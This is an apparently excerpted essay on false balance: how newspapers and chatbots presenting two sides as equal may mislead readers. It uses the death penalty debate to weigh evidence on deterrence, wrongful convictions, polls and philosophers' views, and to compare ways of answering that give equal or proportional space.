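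Boykoff and Boykoff also found that 78% of 367 articles on what to do about global warming gave similar attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. They counted this as bias too, because scientists had called for mandatory action. Inkstain's blog post *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that journalists had misrepresented the science but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff confuse this with the separate question of what ought to be done. The objection is a good one, because climate scientists can establish that emissions warm the planet, but whether governments should force people to cut them also depends on a moral premise about how much the present generation owes to later ones.

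The researchers quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who thought that giving both sides equal weight properly guarded against bias on political and social questions and became a problem only when journalists applied it to science. By Gelbspan's standard, a journalist writing about capital punishment should give equal weight to opposing views of what murderers deserve, but not to opposing claims about deterrence if the research favours one of them.

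These figures describe what newspapers printed, which readers may not have believed. An earlier post, Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), cited surveys in which the American public strongly accepted the scientific consensus despite years of balanced coverage.

The coverage has also improved a great deal. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90% represented the science accurately and only 150, or just under 6%, were falsely balanced. The two studies used different newspapers and categories, so their percentages are not strictly comparable, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. The 2004 figures are out of date as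 a description of journalism today.

### Experiments on readers

In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler tested whether balance misleads readers by varying what people read and then measuring what they believed. He gave all participants an exact count of what the experts thought, which made it hard for balance to have any effect, and then showed some of them one comment from each side as well.

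In three of his studies the experts were film critics. Participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten films had received. Critics had largely praised five and were divided about the other five. Participants then estimated each film's overall score out of 100 on Metacritic, a website that combines reviews. One group saw only the counts. Another group also saw an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such. Since every film has a best and a worst review, the excerpts should hardly have changed anyone's estimate.

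Reading opposing excerpts changed people's estimates of the films' scores slightly. In all three studies, which had between 195 and 301 participants, people who saw the excerpts distinguished less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones. In the first study, they gave the good films an average of 88.4, compared with 90.0 from people who saw only the counts. The gap was larger in the third study, where Koehler had participants rate each excerpt before estimating the film's score, and the averages were 84.0 and 88.9. He also asked how much the critics had agreed with one another. The difference there was much larger, and people who read the opposing excerpts perceived far less agreement.

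Koehler's final study is closer to the usual worry about news coverage. Each of the 393 participants read one of four statements about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed with it. The economists largely agreed about two of the statements. For example, 93% thought a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. They were divided on the other two. For example, 38% agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed. Some participants also read a short comment from an economist on each side.

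The comments made little difference where the economists were divided. Where the economists largely agreed, participants who read the comments perceived less agreement and were less likely to say there was enough to guide government policy. The effect was weaker, and not statistically significant, when Koehler asked how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement. Perhaps the comments affected people's general impressions more than their numerical estimates. Showing the percentages before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement.

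These results are hard to explain if readers are simply making a reasonable inference from limited information. Terzian's radio listeners had little else to go on, but Koehler's participants had the exact figures and knew how he had chosen the comments. Koehler suggests several explanations. People may not allow enough for how evidence was selected. In an older experiment, participants who saw an interview with a cruel prison guard judged other guards by him, even when they knew that the researchers had picked him for his unusual cruelty. Two opposing comments may also make people picture two camps and move their estimates towards an even split, or the conflict may make them less confident. Koehler did not set out to decide between these explanations, and more than one may be right.

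Readers probably make both the reasonable inference and the psychological error. Better information should correct the first but may only partly correct the second. A weight statement can therefore help, even if it doesn't remove the whole effect. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes experiments in which people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that emphasised the expert consensus.

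Other experiments have had mixed results. Koehler cites several in which people who read balanced articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism perceived more disagreement among experts. But in another experiment, reading pairs of conflicting articles made people feel more uncertain about one scientific controversy and less uncertain about another.

### Two-sided answers from chatbots

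In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with one of three kinds of chatbot. Of those who talked to a balanced chatbot, 31% changed their opinion, compared with 59% for a chatbot that always disagreed with them and 33% for one that reinforced their views. Only the difference between the balanced and disagreeing chatbots was statistically significant, and each group had fewer than 30 people. The percentages also don't separate people who moved towards the middle from those who switched sides. The experiment gives some evidence that a balanced chatbot changes fewer minds than one that disagrees, but it doesn't show whether a balanced chatbot makes the two sides seem equally strong.

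There is better evidence that people respond to AI answers that favour one side. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results on publicly debated issues. Those who saw an AI summary that leaned one way reported attitudes and policy preferences closer to the summary's position than those of people who saw no summary. If people trust an AI summary enough to adopt its position, they may also believe a two-sided one that seems to imply a question is open, but this is a guess.

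People can also misjudge which position an AI has taken. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found a noticeable gap between the stance of the AI's responses and the stance participants perceived. Users may therefore not see an answer as neutral, even if it is meant only to set out the arguments.

A chatbot also can't assume that readers will notice small differences in how much attention each side gets. In *Differential Bias*, Palomino, Potthast and colleagues (2022) showed people pairs of texts, each made up of four short arguments from a debate website, and asked which text was more biased. People could tell when the contrast was extreme, as when one text had four arguments on the same side and the other had two on each. They missed subtler differences unless they had some training or a visual aid. If a chatbot gives three arguments for abolishing the death penalty and one for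 keeping it, to reflect its assessment of the evidence, many readers may not notice the imbalance.

### Which parts apply to moral questions?

Most of this evidence is about factual questions or how far experts agree, so it applies most directly to the factual premises of a moral argument. Suppose nearly all criminologists doubted that executions deter murder, and a chatbot quoted one who doubted it and one who didn't. Koehler's results suggest that readers would underestimate the agreement, even if the chatbot also told them how many criminologists held each view.

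Moral premises are harder, partly because it is less clear what an accurate presentation of them would be. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, mention the dispute over whether birth control is progress or a mistake, and ask who would decide which option was unbiased. Also, Terzian's explanation of the implicature starts from factual claims that can't both be true, which she contrasts with matters of taste. The claims that some murderers deserve to die and that nobody does contradict each other, so they look more like rival factual claims than rival tastes. But people expect moral questions to have more than one side, so they have less reason to wonder why an answer includes both.

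False balance can mislead people about morality. Aikin and Casey mention a Texas teacher who asked students to list the positives and negatives of slavery, to give them a "balanced view". A student could reasonably infer that the two lists should carry similar weight. Disagreement about slavery is a particularly poor guide to the strength of the arguments on each side, because slave owners had an obvious motive to keep defending it however bad their arguments were.

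The errors that Koehler describes seem likely to occur with moral questions too, since they don't depend on the subject. His film studies are the most relevant, because whether a film is good is a question of value, and opposing excerpts still made the critics seem more divided than they were. A two-sided answer might similarly lead people to underestimate how many others share a moral view. That is different from overrating a weak argument, since many people can share a view for bad reasons. Koehler asked participants how much the experts agreed, but did not ask them to judge the experts' arguments.

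False balance may distort judgments of moral premises less than judgments of expert opinion. Terzian's listeners could not check the climate data, so they had to rely on the BBC's choice of guests, but someone who reads "an eye for an eye" can spot its absurd implications without consulting an expert. Putting a weak moral argument beside a strong one might even make the weakness easier to see. Researchers could test this by showing one group the slogan alone and another group the slogan beside a well-built argument for abolishing the death penalty, in matching format, then asking both groups how good the slogan is. If false balance affects moral arguments as it does expert opinion, the second group should rate the slogan more highly.

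The results might differ for people who already have firm views, whom Koehler largely avoided by choosing topics that few people feel strongly about. In a well-known 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment two supposed studies, one finding that executions deterred murder and one finding that they did not. Each group thought the study that favoured its own side was more convincing, and both reported becoming surer of their original position. The experiment relied on people's own accounts of how their views had changed, which may exaggerate the effect, but neither group found the two studies equally convincing. A two-sided answer about the death penalty could therefore lead an undecided reader to think the evidence is evenly split, while leaving a lifelong supporter of executions more convinced than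 before.

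## In what sense can one moral argument be stronger than another?

Presenting two arguments as equal is false balance only if one is stronger. When climate scientists disagree with their critics, "stronger" means better supported by evidence. Evidence can also support the factual premises of a moral argument, but it can't show that murderers deserve to die. So calling one moral argument stronger than another must mean more than that the evidence favours it. The easiest way to see what else it means is to look at how moral arguments go wrong.

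### Four defects

A moral argument can be weak because its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, as in "People have always eaten meat, so eating meat is acceptable". A vegetarian can agree about the history and still reject the conclusion. A meat-eater can make the argument valid by adding the premise that whatever people have always done is acceptable, but that premise would also have justified slavery.

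A factual premise can be false or merely unsupported. Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote that American criminal convictions have an error rate of 0.027%. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) explain in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* that he divided the number of known exonerations by the number of all felony convictions. Nearly all the exonerations were for murder or rape, but the convictions included those for crimes such as burglary and tax evasion, where hardly anyone looks for mistakes. A defence of capital punishment that relies on his figure has a false premise. An unsupported premise may turn out to be true, but nobody yet has good reason to rely on it.

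Some arguments need a moral premise that few people accept on reflection. The premise that animal suffering doesn't matter would defeat most objections to factory farming, but few people still believe it after imagining a man who burns a cat for fun. Rawls described this kind of reflection as moving between general principles and judgements about particular cases, revising whichever seems less secure until they fit together. Opinion polls don't measure what people would believe after doing this.

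Finally, a principle can prove too much by supporting conclusions that its own holders reject. If people may eat animals because animals are less intelligent than adult humans, they may also eat human babies. People also apply this principle inconsistently. YouGov found that Americans clearly distinguish commonly eaten animals, such as chickens and cows, from pets and animals known for their intelligence, but many people eat pigs, which are intelligent. Opponents of the death penalty can make the same mistake. If executions are wrong because a state must never adopt a policy that will kill some innocent people, then building motorways is also wrong, because some innocent people will die on them.

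Someone whose principle has an unwelcome consequence can always accept the consequence. Kant did this when he said it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Most readers have concluded that Kant's principle was too strict, but he wasn't inconsistent. An unwelcome consequence shows that a person must give up either the principle or their objection to the consequence, but it doesn't show which.

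People with opposed values are less likely to agree that a moral premise is bad than to agree that an argument has one of the other three defects, so arguments with those three defects are the clearest examples of weak ones. But a side with one good argument still has a good case, even if its other arguments are bad.

### Do executions deter murder?

The deterrence argument depends on the premise that executions prevent murders that long imprisonment would not. Since 1976, when the US Supreme Court allowed executions to resume, some researchers have concluded that executions save large numbers of lives, others that they lead to more murders, and others that they make no difference. A National Research Council committee reviewed the research in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) and concluded that the studies are "not informative" about whether capital punishment lowers the homicide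 rate, raises it or has no effect, and that they should not influence policy.

The committee's main complaint was that the studies did not address how much execution deters murder beyond the alternative, a long prison sentence. None of the studies accounted for the severity of prison sentences. A state that often executes murderers may also give other murderers longer sentences, and a researcher who ignores this could credit executions with a fall in murders that the longer sentences caused.

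Researchers also made implausible assumptions about what potential murderers know. Many assumed that potential murderers respond to the actual risk of execution, though even experts disagree about how to calculate it. States had executed only 15% of the people sentenced to death since 1976, and courts had reversed many of the other sentences. The results depended heavily on which measure of risk a researcher chose, and nobody had shown that any measure was better than the rest. Other researchers tested whether murders fell when executions rose above their usual trend, without explaining why potential murderers would be keeping track of that trend.

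Even if researchers knew exactly what murderers believed, they could not observe what a state's homicide rate would have been under different laws. They filled this gap with strong assumptions, such as that punishments vary across states as randomly as if assigned in an experiment.

Opponents of the death penalty sometimes make the invalid inference that, because no study has shown that executions deter, they do not. The National Research Council specifically warned against this: "A lack of evidence is not evidence for or against the hypothesis."

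The same uncertainty affects the case for abolition. The argument from wrongful executions includes the premise that long imprisonment protects the public about as well as execution does. If the research can't show whether executions deter more than prison does, an abolitionist who cites the 2012 review against the deterrence argument has to admit that the review leaves this premise unsupported too.

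Which side loses more depends on who has the burden of proof. Many people think a state needs positive evidence of a benefit before it kills anyone. By that standard, someone who relies on deterrence has not made their case. Van den Haag, who preferred to bet on deterrence, put the burden on opponents of execution. This disagreement is about a moral premise, and better statistics would not resolve it.

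Later research has not settled the factual question. In 2013 Charles Manski, a member of the committee, and John Pepper reanalysed homicide rates from the 1970s and found that some assumptions imply that the death penalty deters murder and others that it increases murder. *Estimating the effect of death penalty moratoriums on homicide rates* (Criminology & Public Policy, 2022) compares four states that had suspended executions with weighted combinations of other states and reports no significant effect on homicide. That is some evidence against a large deterrent effect, but states that suspend executions have usually been carrying out few of them, so the result is weak evidence about states that execute many people.

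The National Research Council pointed out that even a clear answer on whether the death penalty deters murder would not change everyone's mind, because some people on both sides don't base their case on deterrence. Its committee did not examine the moral arguments or the risk of executing innocent people.

### How many people on death row are innocent?

The premise that courts sometimes sentence innocent people to death is much better supported. Gross and colleagues examined the records of 7,482 people whom American courts sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004. By the end of that period, 117 of them (1.6%) had been exonerated, meaning that officials had determined they were no longer legally guilty of the crime.

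That percentage underestimates how many were innocent, partly because some had only recently arrived on death row and an exoneration took ten years on average. In addition, more than a third had left death row for other prisons after courts or governors changed their sentences or convictions. Lawyers and judges work much harder to find mistakes while a prisoner might be executed than after that threat is removed. Prisoners who no longer faced execution were exonerated at about one eighth the rate of those who did.

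To correct for this, the researchers used a method from medical trials that accounts for patients who leave early. For each point after conviction, they calculated the proportion exonerated among the people still facing execution, then combined these proportions. Suppose two of 1,000 prisoners facing execution are exonerated in the first year, and one of the 500 still facing execution is exonerated in the second. Dividing the three exonerations by the original 1,000 prisoners gives 0.3%. But the rate was 0.2% in each year, so a prisoner who stayed on death row for both years had about a 0.4% chance of being exonerated.

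Gross and colleagues estimated that 4.1% of people sentenced to death would be exonerated if they all stayed on death row for 21.4 years, with a margin of error from 2.8% to 5.2%. The calculation assumes that prisoners who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed, which probably isn't true. Courts and governors often spare prisoners whose guilt they doubt, and executed prisoners are probably less likely to be innocent. When the researchers instead assumed that none of the executed prisoners would have been exonerated, and that those moved to other prisons would have been exonerated at twice the average rate, the estimate rose to 4.4%.

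Some exonerated people may be guilty. If a tenth of them were, the estimate would fall from 4.1% to 3.7%, and if a fifth were, it would fall to 3.3%. But the method also counts innocent people as guilty if their innocence never came to light. The researchers think this error is larger, so they regard 4.1% as a conservative estimate.

The figure does not mean that 4.1% of executed people were innocent. If it did, the United States would have executed more than 50 innocent people in about 35 years, and Gross and colleagues don't believe that happened. They do think it "all but certain" that several of the 1,320 people executed since 1977 were innocent. The number of exonerations has kept growing, reaching about 200 in 2024, but the larger total doesn't by itself show that the rate has changed, because courts have had more time to find old mistakes.

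These findings support the abolitionist's premise that a state which regularly executes people will eventually execute someone innocent. They give less support to her next premise, that a court can release a wrongly imprisoned person but can do nothing for a dead one. The court probably won't release a prisoner whose lawyers have moved on to clients who face execution. Gross and colleagues think that most innocent people convicted of capital murder are imprisoned for life "and then forgotten". Abolishing the death penalty would save innocent people from execution but might also leave more of them in prison with nobody looking into their cases. The two punishments still differ in whether a mistake can be corrected, but the difference is smaller in practice than abolitionists often suggest.

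Evidence about innocence may also persuade people who are unmoved by evidence about deterrence. A retributivist can ignore deterrence but must count each wrongful execution as an injustice, because an innocent person does not deserve to die. *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty* describes Japanese experiments that gave participants different rates of false conviction, including 4.1% and Scalia's 0.027%. It cites Wu's earlier finding that attitudes change most somewhere between 1% and 4.1%, and suggests that 4.1% may be enough to turn even retributivists against executions.

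### What the public and philosophers think

A writer who finds arguments hard to assess might count their supporters instead. OpenAI's rule on proportion partly encourages this, since it mentions a position's acceptance as well as its evidential support. But the result depends on whom the writer counts, and even on how they ask.

Two American polls from 2026 found quite different levels of support for the death penalty. In a Gallup survey, 49% of adults favoured it for convicted murderers, the lowest figure since 1971 (Jones, 2026, *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*). In a Pew Research Center survey from July, 66% did (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026, *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*).

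Much of the gap probably comes from the survey method. Pew's survey was mostly online, while Gallup conducts its death penalty polls by telephone. When Pew used both methods at nearly the same time in 2019 and again in 2020, it found 9 to 13 points less support by telephone. Perhaps some people are reluctant to tell an interviewer that they favour executions.

Opinion also changes for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the arguments. According to Miller (2026), in *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*, Gallup found 42% support in 1966 and 80% in 1994, and its latest poll followed a failed execution in Tennessee. Support rose and then fell without philosophers finding a major new argument for the death penalty and later refuting it.

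Polls give some evidence of which arguments matter to people. Oliphant and Cerda found that 59% of Americans think the death penalty does not deter serious crime. Since 66% favour it, at least a quarter of adults favour it while believing that it doesn't deter. They also found that 73% think there is some risk of executing an innocent person, so at least 39% of adults favour the penalty despite believing that this risk exists.

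Professional philosophers have very different views from the public. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* give philosophers' answers to 100 questions in 2020, including whether capital punishment is permissible and whether people may eat animals in ordinary circumstances. The best comparisons are with polls on whether the public considers these practices moral. For capital punishment, the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (2026) reports a Gallup poll. For eating meat, Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026) uses surveys from the spring of 2025.

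| Issue | Who answered | Acceptable | Wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | US adults, online | 68% | 28% | Oliphant and Cerda |
| Death penalty | US adults, Gallup | 52% | 39% | Death Penalty Information Center |
| Death penalty | Philosophers | 18% | 75% | PhilPeople |
| Eating meat | US adults | 96%, including those who say it is not a moral issue | 4% at most | Pew Research Center |
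| Eating meat | Philosophers | 48% | 45% | PhilPeople |

Even these questions are not identical. Someone can think execution is permissible in principle and still oppose it because she distrusts the courts. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Public Opinion* page makes a similar point, that questions about the death penalty in the abstract don't measure what people think of it as states practise it. But differences in wording can't explain why almost half of philosophers object to eating meat and almost nobody else does.

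The arguments about meat don't closely match either group's opinions. A common argument against factory farming starts from the premise that it is wrong to cause serious suffering without a good reason, which most meat-eaters accept. The other premises are that factory farms cause serious suffering, which is hard to deny, and that the pleasure of eating meat is not a good enough reason. Meat-eaters can dispute the last premise, or reply that one person's shopping makes no difference to how many animals farmers raise. Both replies deserve an answer, but the argument is much better than one would guess from a poll in which 96% of people see nothing wrong with eating meat. It also supports a narrower conclusion than many vegetarians want, because it doesn't apply to a deer that a hunter kills instantly.

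### Are moral philosophers experts?

If 75% of climate scientists rejected a claim about the climate, most people would take that as good evidence against it. It is less clear whether they should treat philosophers' rejection of capital punishment the same way.

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in "Moral Experts" (1972) that philosophers have an advantage in answering moral questions. They have practice in spotting invalid arguments, they understand moral concepts, and they can think about these questions full-time. He thought it would be surprising if none of this made them more likely to reach sound conclusions. He didn't claim that philosophers are better people, or that knowing what is right makes anyone do it.

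The advantages he lists help most in detecting invalid steps and principles that prove too much. They are less obviously useful for deciding whether a murderer deserves to die, where a philosopher may have to rely on the same kind of intuition as everyone else. They don't help with deterrence, which a criminologist is likely to know more about.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that moral experts are hard to identify. Someone who knows no meteorology can check a weather forecaster's record by seeing whether it rained, but nobody can check a philosopher's record on capital punishment without already having a view about it. A supporter and an opponent of capital punishment would probably disagree about which philosophers have the best moral judgement. McGrath also argues that a person doesn't know her view is true if someone disagrees with it and she has no more reason to think that the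 other person is mistaken than that she is.

McGrath has also written about why deferring to others on moral questions seems odd. It is normal to believe that a bridge is safe because an engineer said so. But a man who thinks that eating meat is wrong, and whose only reason is that a philosopher told him, seems to be missing something, even if the philosopher is right. One explanation is that people want to understand why an act is wrong, as well as know that it is. Another is that he can't tell which philosophers to trust. The first explanation allows philosophers to be experts whose views are good evidence, but the second does not.

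Mathematicians have nothing like the weather to check their theorems against either, but they can check each other's proofs, and they nearly always come to agree. Few people doubt their expertise. Philosophers don't agree even about the foundations of ethics. In the 2020 survey, 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences), 31% towards consequentialism (the view that only consequences matter) and 37% towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character.

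This makes their agreement about capital punishment more interesting, because people with such different theories presumably oppose it for different reasons. Their agreement might show that the case for abolition is good from several starting points, or only that the sort of people who become philosophers already opposed the death penalty. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that philosophers favoured socialism over capitalism by 53% to 30%, which suggests that they are well to the left of the American public. Oliphant and Cerda found that only 36% of Democrats with postgraduate degrees favour the death penalty, compared with 66% of all adults. Philosophers' opposition to executions is therefore less remarkable when compared with the views of highly educated people on the left.

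Views on eating meat provide similarly mixed evidence. Among philosophers specialising in ethical theory, 49% favoured vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 45% of all respondents. If expertise leads people to the right answer, whatever it is, one might expect specialists to differ more from their colleagues.

Bourget and Chalmers think their survey can show which views philosophers take seriously, but they don't claim that it is a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. Only 23% of the 7,685 philosophers they invited completed the survey, and all of them worked in English-speaking countries or published in English.

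We can reasonably give philosophers' views some weight, particularly when they agree that an argument is invalid or has consequences its supporters would reject. Their agreement about a basic moral premise is weaker evidence than a scientific consensus. For example, 75% of philosophers think capital punishment is impermissible, which is worth knowing but doesn't justify treating retributivists like climate change deniers.

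### Relativism and expressivism

Some philosophers deny that there are moral facts for anyone to be an expert about, or think that such facts depend on people's attitudes. If they are right, it might seem a mistake to call one moral argument stronger than another. In the survey, 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and 26% towards anti-realism. The anti-realists may still be right, and dismissing them because most philosophers disagree would be circular, since whether to trust majorities is itself in question.

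Relativists think that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a society or a person. On this view, the argument from desert may be strong in a society that believes in retribution and weak in one that doesn't, so a relativist who calls an argument strong has to say whose standards she is using. She can't say that one of these societies has the correct standards, but she can say that Scalia's figure is wrong in both, and that a society which imprisons rapists can't consistently insist that every punishment copy the crime.

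Expressivists think moral statements express attitudes rather than describe facts. On this view, someone who says executions are wrong is closer to protesting than reporting. Facts still matter, because attitudes often depend on them. Charles Stevenson, who defended an early version of this view, observed that people who disagree in attitude may come to agree when they learn they were mistaken about the facts. For example, someone who favours executions only because she thinks they save lives may stop favouring them if she learns that they don't.

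Expressivists find it harder to explain why moral arguments can be valid. An example is the argument "If executing people is wrong, then helping at executions is wrong. Executing people is wrong. Therefore, helping at executions is wrong." The conclusion clearly follows. But someone who asserts only the first premise hasn't expressed disapproval of executions, since she might be in favour of them. So if "executing people is wrong" expresses disapproval in the second premise, as expressivists hold, it seems to mean something different in the first, and an argument whose words change meaning between premises is not valid.

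Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem. Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard reply that attitudes and plans can clash, as beliefs can. For example, a person might disapprove of executions and of helping with anything she disapproves of. If she is still happy to help at an execution, her attitudes clash. Philosophers still dispute whether such replies fully work, but expressivists offer them because they want to keep the distinction between good and bad moral reasoning.

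Error theorists, about 5% of philosophers in the survey, go further and think all moral claims are false because they refer to moral facts that don't exist. An error theorist can't accept either side's conclusion about what murderers deserve. She can still notice that one argument relies on a false statistic, or that its author would reject what his principle implies about torture, because checking facts and consistency doesn't require believing in moral facts.

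### Deep disagreement and the burdens of judgment

People who believe in moral facts may still doubt that arguments can settle what they are. Robert Fogelin argued in "The Logic of Deep Disagreements" (1985) that arguing normally takes place against a background of shared beliefs and shared ways of resolving disputes. Two people who disagree about the date of a battle can look it up, because they trust the same sorts of books. When people don't share enough of this background, Fogelin thought, they can't resolve their disagreement by argument and can only try to persuade each other in other ways. He called such disagreements deep and gave abortion as an example. The people involved need not be ignorant, biased or confused, and a heated disagreement isn't necessarily a deep one.

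Part of the dispute about capital punishment is deep in this sense. A retributivist who thinks that the worst murderers deserve to die and an abolitionist who thinks that nobody can lose the right to life may agree on every fact and find no further premise that both accept. If Fogelin is right, neither can show the other that the other's argument is weaker. But people who disagree about whether executions deter, or about how many innocent people courts sentence to death, share ways of finding out, even if research on deterrence has so far failed to settle the question. A topic can therefore include both deep and ordinary disagreements.

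The philosopher Richard Feldman replied that a deep disagreement can still have a rational resolution, because people who can't find an argument that favours either side can suspend judgement. That advice is sensible for some questions, but less satisfying when someone has to act, such as a governor who must decide by midnight whether to stop an execution.

Rawls offered a less pessimistic explanation of why disagreements last. *Political Liberalism* (1993) lists several "burdens of judgment" that can lead careful, reasonable people to different conclusions. Evidence can be complex and conflicting, as it is on deterrence. People can agree that mercy and justice both matter but weigh them differently. Concepts such as cruelty are vague and have hard cases. Experience also affects judgment, so the daughter of a murder victim and the daughter of an exonerated prisoner may honestly see the death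 penalty differently. Most philosophers seem to accept something like this, since 70% of those who answered the question in the 2020 survey thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

Rawls mainly wanted to explain why citizens should not use state power to impose their whole view of life on reasonable people who reject it. His explanation doesn't cover people who disagree for bad reasons, such as the slave owners who profited from the practice they defended. He did not conclude that every answer is equally good, or that nobody can be right. Someone who accepts his account can believe that the retributivist is wrong about what murderers deserve, and argue for that as hard as she likes, without expecting every reasonable person to agree.

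## What can an answer do when the arguments are unequal?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether governments should abolish the death penalty, and one of the usual arguments is clearly weaker than the others. The chatbot could give both sides the same space or give the weaker argument less. It could state both cases with equal care and add a weight statement, a sentence on how well supported each side or premise is. It could point out which premise each argument depends on, or explain what follows if the user accepts that premise. Or it could give a verdict. The chatbot could combine several of these methods, but each has drawbacks.

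### Equal space for both sides

Equal space is easy to check. A supporter of executions who suspects a chatbot of bias can count the arguments on each side without trusting anyone's opinion of their quality. The method also gives the chatbot's own leanings fewer chances to affect the answer, because nobody has to decide which side is better. A student preparing for a debate may want exactly this:

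> Supporters argue that the worst murderers deserve to die, and that life in prison is too mild a punishment for what they did. They also argue that the threat of execution deters some murders, so keeping the death penalty saves innocent lives. Opponents argue that courts sometimes convict innocent people, and that a state can release a wrongly convicted prisoner only if it hasn't executed them. They also argue that governments misuse their powers, so no government should be able to kill its prisoners.

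Each side has two arguments and 42 words. Nothing in the answer is false, because it only reports what people argue. But the two paragraphs match so closely that a reader would probably infer that the claim about deterrence is about as well supported as the claim about wrongful convictions. In fact, researchers can't say whether executions deter murder, while they have good evidence that American courts have sentenced innocent people to death.

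Giving each side equal space still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose which arguments to include. If one side has four good arguments and the other has one, the writer can only match them by cutting three good arguments from the first side or adding three bad ones to the second. If a side has no good arguments, a writer with a paragraph to fill will be tempted to build an "iron man", a version of the side's case that makes it look stronger than it is.

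### Less space for weaker arguments

The BBC and Wikipedia both reject equal space for opposing views as a general rule. The BBC's editorial guidelines ask for "due impartiality", where "due" means appropriate to the subject, and they allow journalists to give a minority view less weight than a prevailing consensus. Ofcom, Britain's broadcasting regulator, covers due impartiality and due accuracy in the same section of its *BBC Online Material Code*. The two are connected because a report that presents a settled question as open misrepresents the state of the evidence, even if it treats its guests fairly. In September 2018, the BBC told its journalists that they didn't need to include climate change deniers for balance, just as they didn't need someone to deny the result of a football match.

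The BBC has applied the principle unevenly. During the 2019 election campaign, the Conservatives claimed that they were building 40 new hospitals. Researchers who compared the BBC's reports found that its main television news bulletin set this claim beside a rebuttal from Labour without telling viewers which side the evidence supported, while the fact-checkers on its website concluded that the claim was wrong.

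Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to represent views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, not their popularity with the public or other editors. A view held by only a tiny minority may get no mention at all, so the article on the Earth doesn't discuss people who think it is flat. The policy is much stricter about moral claims. Editors may report that a particular person has called genocide evil, but may not say so in Wikipedia's own voice. OpenAI's rules, by contrast, have a model say plainly that genocide is wrong.

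Due weight works well for the shape of the Earth, because reliable sources agree and have good reasons to. On capital punishment, an editor who relied on philosophy journals would probably give abolitionists most of the space, while one who relied on American court decisions would give supporters much more. Neither division of space would show how good the arguments are.

Proportional weight also saves attention for arguments that deserve it. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, points out that classroom time is limited and that raising a settled question can itself create doubt. A teacher shouldn't ask whether Jewish people are evil, for example, if nobody in the class believes it. Likewise, a chatbot needn't introduce users to an obscure and terrible argument. This is a good reason to leave out arguments few people have heard, but not deterrence, which many people already find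 convincing.

A proportional answer on the death penalty might read:

> Supporters of the death penalty argue that the worst murderers deserve to die. Some also argue that the threat of execution deters murder. Opponents argue that courts sometimes convict innocent people, and that a state can release someone it wrongly imprisoned but can't undo an execution. Researchers estimate that about one in 25 people sentenced to death in the United States is innocent. Opponents also argue that governments misuse their powers, so no government should be able to kill its prisoners.

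Opponents now get about three times as many words as supporters. A reader who notices will probably infer that the writer is against the death penalty, but she can't tell whether the supporters' paragraph is short because their evidence is poor, because few people agree with them, or because the writer dislikes them. The answer also treats the argument from desert unfairly. The evidence for deterrence is poor, but the writer has shortened the supporters' whole case, including this moral argument, which that evidence doesn't affect.

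Some readers won't draw any conclusion from an imbalance between the arguments. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three experiments that tested a version of proportional weight with 887 people, mostly students at German universities. Participants read about a fictitious disease and a recommended vaccine, then watched a mock television discussion in which a denier questioned the vaccine's safety and the trustworthiness of health authorities. In some versions, three advocates of vaccination faced three deniers, and in others five advocates faced one denier. Participants reported their attitude to the vaccine and intention to get it before and after watching.

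The discussion made people less favourable to vaccination, and outnumbering the deniers did not reliably reduce the damage. The first experiment, with 101 people, gave tentative evidence that having an advocate answer the denier might help, but the two larger experiments did not confirm this. In both larger experiments, at least 80% of participants remembered exactly how many advocates had taken part.

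Schmid and colleagues varied the number of guests but not the number of arguments. Even in the third experiment, where every guest spoke, they divided the same arguments among more people. An answer that gives one side more arguments might have more effect than adding guests who agree with each other. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that readers will infer how strong a case is from how much space it gets.

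### Equal care with a weight statement

Instead of hinting at its assessment through length, a chatbot can state it. It would then present each side's arguments as well as it can and say which premises have good support:

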